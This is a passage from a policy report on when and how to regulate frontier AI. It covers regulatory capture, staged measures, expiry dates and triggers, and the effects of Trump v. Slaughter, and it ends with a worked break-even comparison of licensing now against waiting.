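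One of their examples is a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool. Suppose the flaw causes $1 million of damage in the first week and the damage doubles each week as the flaw spreads, while extra checks would cost $10 million a week. Over the first five weeks, the checks would cost more than the damage. After ten weeks, they would have cost $100 million, compared with just over $1 billion in damage.

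The result depends on how fast the harm grows. If it doubled every three years, a three-year delay would leave the legislature with a problem twice as large, not a thousand times as large. Growth also stops once a flaw has spread to every system it can reach. Kolt and colleagues accept that AI systems with few connections to others probably pose less severe risks, and that researchers still need to study particular settings before anyone can set thresholds for action.

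The costs of early action can multiply too. If a captured licence cut an industry's growth from 25% a year to 20%, after twenty years the industry would be less than half the size it would otherwise have been. Kolt and his co-authors have smaller steps in mind, such as requiring extra protections when the first results of a safety test look bad. A developer can remove those protections later at little cost, so their costs probably add rather than multiply.

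The same reasoning about pandemics also led officials to act early against swine flu in 1976, and the epidemic never came. They knew that in 1957 pandemic flu had spread before most of the vaccine reached anyone, so they decided not to wait for better evidence. One member of the advisory committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an outbreak, but the committee never properly discussed the idea. Storing the vaccine would have kept most of the benefit of acting early if it could have been distributed fast enough, which some officials doubted.

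## Choosing measures that can be tightened or withdrawn

A legislature that is unsure about an AI licence has options between the full licence and nothing. It could make developers report their safety tests, pay government scientists to check the results, pass a licence that takes effect only if the tests reveal a particular danger, or give the licence an expiry date. It can compare these measures by how easily it could withdraw each one if companies captured it, and by how much each would lower the chance that AI-empowered actors later block stronger safeguards.

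### Preparing to regulate

Winter and Bullock call their strategy "radical optionality". They want governments to build expertise, sources of information and legal authority now, and to leave heavy restrictions until the need for them is clear. Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
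- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight.
- Governments need years to build the institutions for that oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The case for starting now depends most on the last assumption. If a government could hire a hundred specialists and set up secure testing in a month, it could safely wait. But both the US and the EU struggle to hire AI experts, because private companies may pay many times a government salary. Britain's AI Security Institute has about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little.

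The table lists Winter and Bullock's main measures. The answers to the two questions are this report's judgements, and Winter and Bullock do not rate the measures this way.

| Measure | How easy to withdraw if captured | Effect on later blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Developers report test results and security measures to an agency, and publish what isn't sensitive | Easy, because few companies would profit from keeping it | Moderate: legislators and voters get evidence |
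| Employees can report serious risks to the government without punishment | Easy, and there is little to capture | Moderate: reveals what companies might withhold |
| The government hires experts and tests models itself | Fairly easy, by changing its leaders or budget | Large, if a later law gives the experts something to enforce |
| Independent auditors check developers' safety plans | Harder, because audit firms would defend their business | Moderate, if developers don't choose the auditors |
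| The government sets voluntary standards to protect models from theft | Easy, unless public contracts require them | Small, though a government can't control a stolen model |

Winter and Bullock write that these measures would impose "only negligible burdens on AI companies" and that taxpayers would bear the cost. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. They estimate that about five companies would each have had to send the department one email every few months. OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes to the details, but none of the affected companies objected to the basic idea. In *Import AI 456*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, agrees with all of Winter and Bullock's recommendations.

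The claim is convincing for reports, although preparing one takes more work than sending it, but less so for audits, which Winter and Bullock concede are "not quite as light-touch". The companies' approval is also limited evidence, because a developer may welcome a measure that costs little or that would hardly restrain it.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should spend almost unlimited money, effort and political capital on these preparations. In their view, a 5% chance of improving how society handles its most important invention would justify the expense, even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. That may be true of money, but political capital is scarcer. For example, a senator who trades away a vote on licensing to pass a hiring bill may not get that vote back.

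### Objections to building capacity first

Winter and Bullock acknowledge that regulators given new powers might see problems that don't exist and use those powers too soon. They argue that deliberately weakening regulators is a short-sighted way to prevent overregulation, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They add that most of their measures provide information or staff, not power to stop a company. In a shorter version of the argument, Bullock (2026) admits that he can't rule out abuse of the new authority.

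Officials used broad powers abruptly in 2026. In *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*, Wilf-Townsend (2026) recalls that the defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused certain contract terms, and a federal court blocked the label. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came in a Friday-evening order that, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the security concern. These events are a good reason not to add broad emergency powers, although refusing to add them would not have prevented either action, because officials relied on existing powers both times. Winter and Bullock left such emergency powers out of their proposal because a government could abuse them.

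Another difficulty is that nobody has said when a government should stop preparing and start restricting, which a reader of Bullock's article called the harder problem. Winter and Bullock write that binding rules could become necessary if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks are appearing, but people could argue for years about whether that has happened, and companies that oppose a licence could keep asking for more evidence. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, but they don't propose the conditions.

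The capacity might also disappear before anyone needed it. The Commerce Department abandoned its reporting rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, even though the companies had accepted the idea. Hardly anyone has a reason to defend a rule that costs companies almost nothing. Winter and Bullock don't answer this objection directly, but they want Congress to establish the government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), by statute and fund it properly. A president could not then abolish it by order, though Congress could still cut its budget.

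If companies had become able to block new laws, even a secure agency with excellent evidence could not require a licence unless the legislature had already passed a binding rule that the agency could bring into force.

### Keeping market power out of politics

Callander is more concerned with the industry's political power. He recommends a dedicated agency, which would be hard for the industry to weaken through legislation because the bill would need enough votes to overcome a filibuster.

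Callander also suggests the smaller step of giving an existing agency clear authority over AI in advance. American agencies have overlapping powers, so companies and activists can "venue shop", or take their case to whichever agency is friendliest. Congress could decide now whether it wants lawyers, economists or engineers in charge.

Either arrangement would make it harder for the industry to block rules later, because the authority would exist before the industry reached full strength. But Congress would need the same votes to repair a captured agency as to weaken a good one. Callander doesn't say how Congress should correct the agency if companies do capture it.

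His most ambitious remedy is regulation that would separate the industry's richest businesses from those with the most jobs and public sympathy. For example, a law might stop the developers of large models from owning the companies that build hospital software with those models. The separate companies would have different interests, so they might lobby against each other and reveal information that a united industry would withhold. Rival AI companies already backed opposing sides in the 2026 elections, but they could settle that dispute more easily than they could undo a legal separation.

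Separation might lower the chance of blocking more than any other measure considered here, but it would be very hard to reverse. A company that had sold its hospital business might never get it back, and a developer that owned no such business would have an obvious reason to support a rule that broke up its rivals. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) also warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that decentralising the AI industry may make enforcement harder. Preventing some new mergers would be more cautious, because the government could end this policy at any time without having to put companies back together.

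### How *Trump v. Slaughter* affects an AI agency

When Callander wrote in April 2025, a Supreme Court precedent from 1935 still allowed Congress to protect the leaders of some agencies from dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Court overruled it 6–3 and held that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The Court reasoned that an agency exercises executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses or sues them, and that the Constitution gives executive power to the president.

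An AI licensing agency would almost certainly do some of these things. Congress could still give its commissioners seven-year terms, but the president could dismiss them at any time. Lewis's survival figures for protected agencies are therefore a poor guide to a new one. On the same day, the Court let the governors of the Federal Reserve keep their protection from dismissal because of the Fed's distinct history, which an AI agency would not share.

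The decision makes captured officials easier to remove, since a new president could replace them all at once. But a developer seeking favours may now need to persuade only the president, and Congress could find it harder to take back the agency's powers. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, described a "ratchet effect". Congress can delegate a power by a simple majority, but a president who controls that power will probably veto a bill to reclaim it, so Congress may need two-thirds of both chambers. Nearly 300 provisions once let Congress cancel agencies' decisions without the president's signature, but the Court rejected such vetoes in 1983.

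*The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter Is Misguided*, an opinion article in Tech Policy Press, predicts only a small increase in presidential power, because presidents already nominated commissioners and chose who led the commissions. That may be right for ordinary policy, but the dismissals behind the case left the Federal Trade Commission with no Democrats, so no commissioner from the other party could object publicly if the agency favoured one developer.

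Congress still has some ways to limit the president's control over agencies. In *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a vote large enough to need support from both parties. But an agency might then be unable to act. If the agency licensed AI models, a few empty seats could stop every new model if developers needed its approval, but would end the safeguard if they could go ahead after 60 days without an answer.

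Another response is to separate testing from political decisions. In *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn't need one*, Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, proposes that CAISI and accredited private testers measure what models can do and that elected officials decide how to respond. Wilf-Townsend also sees value in private auditors, because a president can't dismiss them. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

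Companies can capture auditors too. Wilf-Townsend cites a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically under-reported pollution. When auditors were assigned at random, paid fixed fees from a common pool and better monitored, their reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Better audits would still not force a president to act on them. A reader of Freedman's article asked what would make an administration honour a measurement it disliked, and Freedman's proposal relies mainly on the results being public.

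Congress might still be able to protect an official body from presidential control if the body only investigates and reports. The Supreme Court noted that earlier cases had distinguished such work from executive power, but it did not decide where the boundary lies. The president might be entitled to control a body that could force companies to hand over their records.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date reverses the ratchet that Gorsuch described. Reformers need both chambers of Congress and the president's signature to repeal a captured licensing requirement that has no end date, but if the requirement expires after five years, its supporters need those same approvals to keep it.

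The Texas Sunset Act of 1977 applies this idea to state agencies. According to its 2008 guide, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reviews more than 150 agencies every 12 years, and in most cases the law abolishes an agency automatically unless the legislature votes to continue it. The Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* reports that in 603 reviews since 1977, the state has abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright and another 54 whose work it transferred or consolidated.

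Outright abolition therefore followed about 7% of the reviews. If each review covered 12 years, that is about 0.6% a year, within the range already estimated for captured rules. The threat of expiry seems to have been better at producing corrections than abolitions. In *What does “Sunset” mean?*, the Texas Sunset Advisory Commission reports that 80% of the changes to state law it has recommended since 2001 have passed. The commission is describing its own success, and some of those changes may have been minor.

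Elsewhere, evidence on whether temporary laws get renewed is mixed. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017), in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation*, found that most of the temporary laws he studied in Israel's parliament had expired, contrary to what scholars usually assume. But the Westminster Foundation for Democracy (WFD, 2022) warned that expiry dates often fail to stop governments from continuing emergency laws. Neither source is about captured rules, whose beneficiaries would campaign for renewal.

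Legislators can also come to renew laws routinely. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* suggests that American states gained most from their first rounds of review, before agencies learned how to survive them. It recommends requiring a vote for each renewal instead of allowing automatic extensions. But temporary bills may be easier to pass. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses*, cite earlier research suggesting that bills with expiry dates are more likely to become law.

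However, an expiry date can remove good safeguards more often than captured rules. Suppose 100 rules are due to expire, 30 of them captured and 70 of them useful safeguards (the numbers here are invented). Companies lobby for the captured rules and against the safeguards, so Congress renews 80% of the captured rules but only 60% of the safeguards. As a result, 6 captured rules and 28 useful safeguards expire.

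A safeguard can lapse even when hardly anyone opposes it. In July 2023, a federal programme that required high-risk chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists expired. The House of Representatives had just voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but one senator objected to passing the extension quickly. Texas also nearly lost its transportation department in 2009, when a bill to continue it failed. The Texas Comptroller records that the state needed a special session to save it. Legislators might not make the same effort for an AI safeguard that powerful companies dislike.

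An expiry date is most dangerous when it falls after companies have gained the power to block any new law. They could then end a temporary safeguard by blocking its renewal. To end a permanent one, they would have to get a repeal passed, which takes more power than blocking a bill. An expiry date therefore suits the parts of a law that keep out competitors or override stricter state laws, but it is much riskier for a duty to report incidents.

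### Mandatory reviews and conditional triggers

A mandatory review leaves a rule in force unless legislators change it, which protects safeguards when legislators fail to act but can also let a captured rule persist. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required the European Commission to assess every year whether the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses needed changing. Winter and Bullock point out that this flexibility is limited because the act fixed some of its central definitions. For instance, it regulates models rather than the companies that make them, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

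A conditional trigger lets legislators vote now on a rule that applies only if something happens later. The US Clean Air Act, for example, requires states to include extra measures in their plans for areas with polluted air, and these take effect without further action if an area misses its deadline for cleaner air. Congress could similarly require a licence for the most capable models once independent tests showed that one of them gave an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon.

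This partly answers the objection that nobody has said when a government should use its authority. It also makes the safeguard harder to block, because legislators would not need to win another vote when the danger appeared. If the danger never appeared, developers would not have to pay for a licence, and no company could use the licence against its competitors.

Triggers can become outdated. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model it was built on. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions because it can act faster than a legislature. But a captured agency could raise the threshold until no model met it, and after *Trump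 v. Slaughter* a president could dismiss officials who refused.

Legislators can also weaken a trigger before anything sets it off, as they weakened AI duties in Europe and Colorado before those duties applied. A trigger is therefore less secure than a rule already in force, but more secure than a plan to pass a rule later, because opponents of the trigger must win a vote to remove it.

### A procedure for choosing

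1. List the measures that could reduce the harm, starting with the lightest. For each one, ask which companies would gain if they captured it.
2. Work out who would have to agree to withdraw the measure. If the president could veto its repeal, treat it as hard to withdraw even if the president can dismiss the officials who run it.
3. Ask what the measure would still achieve if Congress could never pass another AI law. If the answer is nothing, combine it with a binding duty or a trigger.
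4. Adopt without an expiry date the measures that are easy to withdraw and make later blocking harder. Reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers and government testing are the best candidates.
5. If a restrictive measure may be needed but the evidence is still weak, attach it to a trigger. Specify in the statute what evidence would set it off, and don't leave that finding to the developers or the president alone.
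6. Put expiry dates on provisions that exclude competitors or override other laws, and require a vote to renew them. Make sure that reporting duties stay in force if those provisions lapse.

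## A worked comparison with numbers

A legislature deciding whether to require an AI licence now, adopt a lighter measure or wait can combine the main estimates in one formula. The formula can show how large the possible loss would have to be to justify acting early, and which disagreements would change the answer, but it can't establish how dangerous AI is. Every input below is illustrative, even where it falls within a range estimated earlier. Dollar amounts are in billions.

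| Input | Meaning | Base case |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Chance of serious harm without a safeguard | 0.10 |
| *L* | Loss if that harm happens, in today's money | Not fixed |
| *b* | Chance that waiting leads to permanent blocking | 0.30 |
| *c* | Chance that companies capture an early rule | 0.50 |
| *k* | Yearly cost of the rule if captured | 1 |
| *h* | Reform rate per year | 0.02 |
| *r* | Discount rate per year | 0.03 |
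| *e* | Share of the protection that a captured rule still gives | 0.80 |

The value of *b* is much higher than the 1% to 10% estimated for a three-year wait. A 10% risk every three years adds up to about 30% over ten years, so the base case describes a legislature at the high end of that range that ends up waiting ten years instead of three. The reform rate is near the top of the range for captured rules. The discount rate is the one *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended to the British Treasury for most projects. The British government has since lowered its headline rate from 3.5% to 3%, according to the University of York (2026).

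### Deriving the expected losses

If companies capture the licence, the public pays *k* every year until somebody reforms it. A future cost counts for less than a cost today because reform may already have ended it and because people discount the future. The chance of reform reduces the cost's weight at a rate of *h* a year and discounting reduces it at a rate of *r*, so a cost *t* years away has a weight of exp(−(*h* + *r*)*t*). Adding up all future years gives *k*/(*h* + *r*), which is 1/0.05, or 20, in the base case. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) uses the same arithmetic when it adds 1% a year to the discount rate to allow for catastrophes and similar risks.

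Capture happens with probability *c*, so its expected yearly costs come to *c*·*k*/(*h* + *r*). A captured licence also fails to prevent part of the harm, which adds an expected loss of *p*·*L*·*c*·(1 − *e*). A legislature that waits suffers the whole loss if the harm is real and companies have blocked the safeguard. (Strictly, *b* should be the chance of blocking in the cases where the harm is real.)

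- **Expected loss from acting:** *c*·*k*/(*h* + *r*) + *p*·*L*·*c*·(1 − *e*)
- **Expected loss from waiting:** *p*·*L*·*b*

Acting is therefore better when

*p*·*L*·[*b* − *c*(1 − *e*)] > *c*·*k*/(*h* + *r*)

The bracket is the share of protection lost by waiting minus the share lost by acting. In the base case, waiting loses 30% on average and acting loses 10%, so the bracket is 0.20. The right-hand side is 0.50 × 20, or 10. Acting is better if 0.10 × *L* × 0.20 is more than 10, that is, if *L* exceeds 500.

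At $10 million per life, a loss of $500 billion is equivalent to 50,000 deaths. That value comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), which assumes a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. The threshold would be much lower for someone who thinks the harm is likely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) adopts a forecasting group's judgement that full-speed AI development would carry a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. With *p* at 0.75, the threshold falls to about 67.

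Solving for the unknown benefit in this way is called break-even analysis. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, recommends it to regulators who can't put a number on a rule's benefits. His opening example is an American rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars, whose measurable benefits fell at least $200 million short of its costs on most reasonable assumptions. The Department of Transportation adopted it anyway, partly because of the anguish of parents who reverse over their own children. In a break-even analysis, regulators would judge whether the unmeasured benefits are worth at least as much as that shortfall.

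### Costs and harms outside the formula

The formula includes no cost for a licence that companies don't capture, although developers would still have to comply with it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports the European Commission's estimate that the AI Act, as first proposed, would add 6–10% to the cost of investing in high-risk systems. Companies would pay much of that only once, so they would not get it back if the law were later repealed.

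The comparison also omits harm during the wait, which could be large over ten years. Adding $1 billion of expected compliance costs to the base case raises the threshold by $50 billion, and adding $1 billion of expected harm that the licence would have prevented during the wait lowers it by the same amount.

The formula also leaves out the option value of learning during the wait. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by using it more and as time passes. Omitting this learning biases the formula against waiting. But the formula also assumes that any licence adopted later would cost nothing and that companies would never capture it, which biases it towards waiting.

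### Why permanent capture raises the threshold so little

If governments reformed captured rules at 20% a year, the threshold would fall from 500 to about 109. If they never reformed them, the mistake would be permanent instead of lasting 50 years on average, as in the base case, but the threshold would rise only to about 833 because later losses are discounted. At a discount rate of 3%, a loss of 1 a year that lasts for ever has a present value of about 33, and the years after the fiftieth contribute just 22% of that.

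The result is much weaker at a lower discount rate:

| Reform rate | Threshold for *L* at *r* = 7% | At 3% | At 1.5% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year | 93 | 109 | 116 | 122 |
| 2% a year | 278 | 500 | 714 | 1,000 |
| Never reformed | 357 | 833 | 1,667 | 5,000 |

Governments have used much of this range. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that American guidance on regulatory analysis now uses 3% and 7%, after the government revoked a 2023 version that set a uniform 2%. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5% for measures that protect society against severe disasters, such as preparing for pandemics. An AI safeguard might count as such a measure.

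A lower discount rate also makes future harm count for more. Suppose the harm would come 20 years from now and *L* is measured in the money of that time. Cutting the rate from 3% to 1.5% then raises the threshold only from about 911 to 964 in the base case, but from about 1,518 to 2,250 if the rule is never reformed. Someone who cares a great deal about the distant future therefore has more reason to worry about permanent capture, but little more reason to reject a licence that people can eventually reform.

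It seems worth testing several discount rates in this comparison, because using only 3% makes permanent capture look almost harmless. Freeman and Groom advise governments to settle on one rate, and they think real options are a better way to handle lock-in than discounting. Their advice makes sense for comparing ordinary public projects.

### How much a captured rule still protects

Suppose a captured licence keeps only 40% of its protection instead of 80%. Acting now then loses an average of 30% of the protection (0.50 × 0.60), the same as waiting. The bracket becomes zero, so no loss is large enough to justify acting early. At an *L* of 5,000, for example, acting costs 160 and waiting costs 150. If *e* were lower still, a greater danger would strengthen the case for waiting.

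Within the formula, faster reform can't change this answer. The reform rate affects only the yearly harm from capture, which doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is, while the lost protection grows in proportion to *L*. If the danger is large enough, what a captured licence still prevents matters more than how soon people can repeal it.

Some people think a captured rule would prevent very little. The full title of the AI Now Institute's *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* calls weak regulation as bad as none, which would make *e* zero. *Both eyes open* (2023) warns that captured regulation could be worse than none, making *e* negative, if it acts as a smokescreen and discourages decisive action. The paper favours a market of competing private regulators because even a powerful company might struggle to collude with most of them. If so, such a market would lower *c*, though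 the paper does not model capture.

The zero bracket depends on two assumptions, and relaxing either one changes the answer. The first is that reform never restores the lost protection in time. If the harm came in ten years, a 2% annual reform rate would give an 18% chance of reform before then. If that reform restored full protection, acting would be better for losses above about 1,800.

The second assumption is that companies could not capture a licence adopted after the wait. Suppose instead that a later licence would have the same chance of capture, yearly cost and reform rate as an early one, and that the legislature would adopt it only if the danger proved real. Acting early would then be better for losses above about 440, even with *e* at 0.40. Waiting might produce a better-drafted licence, but by then the companies might also have gained the political power that Callander describes.

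The same assumption matters for a short delay. If *e* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.10, the top of the range given earlier for three years, the bracket is again zero, so waiting is better at any *L*. If companies could capture a later licence too, acting would be better when *L* is above about 1,000. A low *e* is therefore a strong reason to redesign a licence so that it still protects people after capture, but a weaker reason to postpone it.

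### Adding a staged measure

A staged measure, such as a duty to report safety tests, might cost much less than a licence and make later blocking less likely. Suppose it costs 1 in total, does not itself protect against harm and lowers the chance of blocking from *b* to *b*′. Its expected loss is 1 + *p*·*L*·*b*′.

When *L* is 500, acting and waiting each have an expected loss of 15. The staged measure has an expected loss of 1 + 50*b*′, so it is the best of the three if it brings *b*′, the chance of blocking, below 0.28.

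| *L* | Cost of acting | Cost of waiting | The staged measure is best if *b*′ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12 | 6 | 0.25 |
| 500 | 15 | 15 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 30 | 0.19 |
| 5,000 | 60 | 150 | 0.12 |

The measure needs to achieve the least when acting and waiting are about equally good, which is also when legislators are most likely to disagree. If the possible loss is very large, a small reduction in *b* is not enough, and the full licence is better.

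A reporting duty might not lower *b* at all if nobody acts on the reports, even though a reduction of two percentage points looks easy. The assumption that the duty would do little harm is more plausible. Casper and colleagues argue that requiring developers to register their largest systems has practically negligible risks compared with the dangers of AI. However, if legislators used the measure as an excuse to do nothing more, *b*′ could be higher than *b*, which would make the measure worse than waiting.

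### How people could misuse the comparison

Someone who wants a particular answer can choose inputs that produce it. The two people below differ only moderately on each input, and both use the base-case values for *k* and *r*.

| | *p* | *b* | *c* | *h* | *e* | Threshold for *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of an early licence | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 69 |
| Opponent | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 15,000 |

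Their thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200, though neither person need be dishonest. Farber's *Breaking Bad?* (2014), a reply to Sunstein, warns that people look for evidence that fits their existing view, and that the simplicity of break-even analysis can make subjective guesses seem more reliable than they are. HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, likewise warns that estimating probabilities is often subjective and can bring "spurious accuracy". The two people could guard against these problems by writing down their inputs and reasons before calculating anything, then each publishing the results for both sets of inputs.

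Farber also warns against asking only whether the harm will probably exceed the break-even point. Suppose there is a 90% chance that *L* is 100 and a 10% chance that it is 10,000. The loss is very likely to be below the break-even point of 500, but its average is 1,090, so acting is better.

Another mistake is to change *b* and *c* independently, because a stronger AI industry would raise both. Suppose a campaigner argues that the industry is growing quickly and raises *b* from 0.30 to 0.50. If nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 500 to 250. But if the same growth raises *c* to 0.80, the threshold falls only to about 471. If the stronger industry also weakens the captured licence so that *e* falls to 0.65, the threshold rises to about 727. Evidence that the industry is becoming more powerful can therefore favour waiting, even though campaigners usually cite it as a reason to hurry.

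People may also treat a reversible mistake as harmless. At a reform rate of 20%, a captured licence lasts five years on average. If *L* is 500, adopting the licence still has an expected loss of about 7, of which 5 comes from lost protection and only 2 from the yearly losses that repeal would end. Compliance costs that developers had already paid would add to this. Opponents of an early licence make the same mistake if they ignore the harm done during a delay.

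### The inputs that most need evidence

HM Treasury asks officials to calculate *switching values*, the points at which a change in one input would reverse a decision. Suppose *L* is 1,000, so that acting is better in the base case by 10. Changing one input at a time gives these switching values:

| Input | Base case | Waiting becomes better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| *b*, chance of blocking | 0.30 | Below 0.20 |
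| *e*, protection left after capture | 0.80 | Below 0.60 |
| *c*, chance of capture | 0.50 | Above 0.75 |
| *p*, chance of serious harm | 0.10 | Below 0.05 |
| *k*, yearly cost of capture | 1 | Above 2 |
| *r*, discount rate | 0.03 | Below 0.005 |
| *h*, reform rate | 0.02 | No value does this |

Researchers have measured the reform rate most carefully, but it can't reverse the decision when the possible loss is this large, because even a captured licence that nobody ever reformed would be better than waiting. The reform rate matters more when the possible loss is close to the threshold, or when *k* is large.

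The chance of blocking and the protection left after capture need evidence most, because they affect the bracket and therefore whether any loss could justify acting. The chance of blocking is also one of the hardest inputs to study, since there are no past cases. Researchers could learn more about *e* by taking existing agencies with a well-documented history of capture and estimating how many accidents, deaths or frauds they still prevented. Studies of how long rules and agencies last don't measure this.

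The size and likelihood of the harm also need evidence, though they may remain disputed the longest. Gan faces a similar problem in modeling how a regulator might slow AI development. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so Gan calculates how productive it would have to be for a regulator to promise both a limit on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a delay of no more than a year. In Gan's scenario, the regulator can promise both only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

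Where facts are missing, Sunstein recommends "conditional justification", in which an agency specifies the conditions under which a rule's benefits would justify its costs. A legislature could do the same for the licence. With the other inputs at their base values, supporters could say that the licence is justified if the possible loss is at least $1 trillion and a captured version would keep at least 60% of its protection. Opponents would then have to say which condition fails or which other input is wrong.
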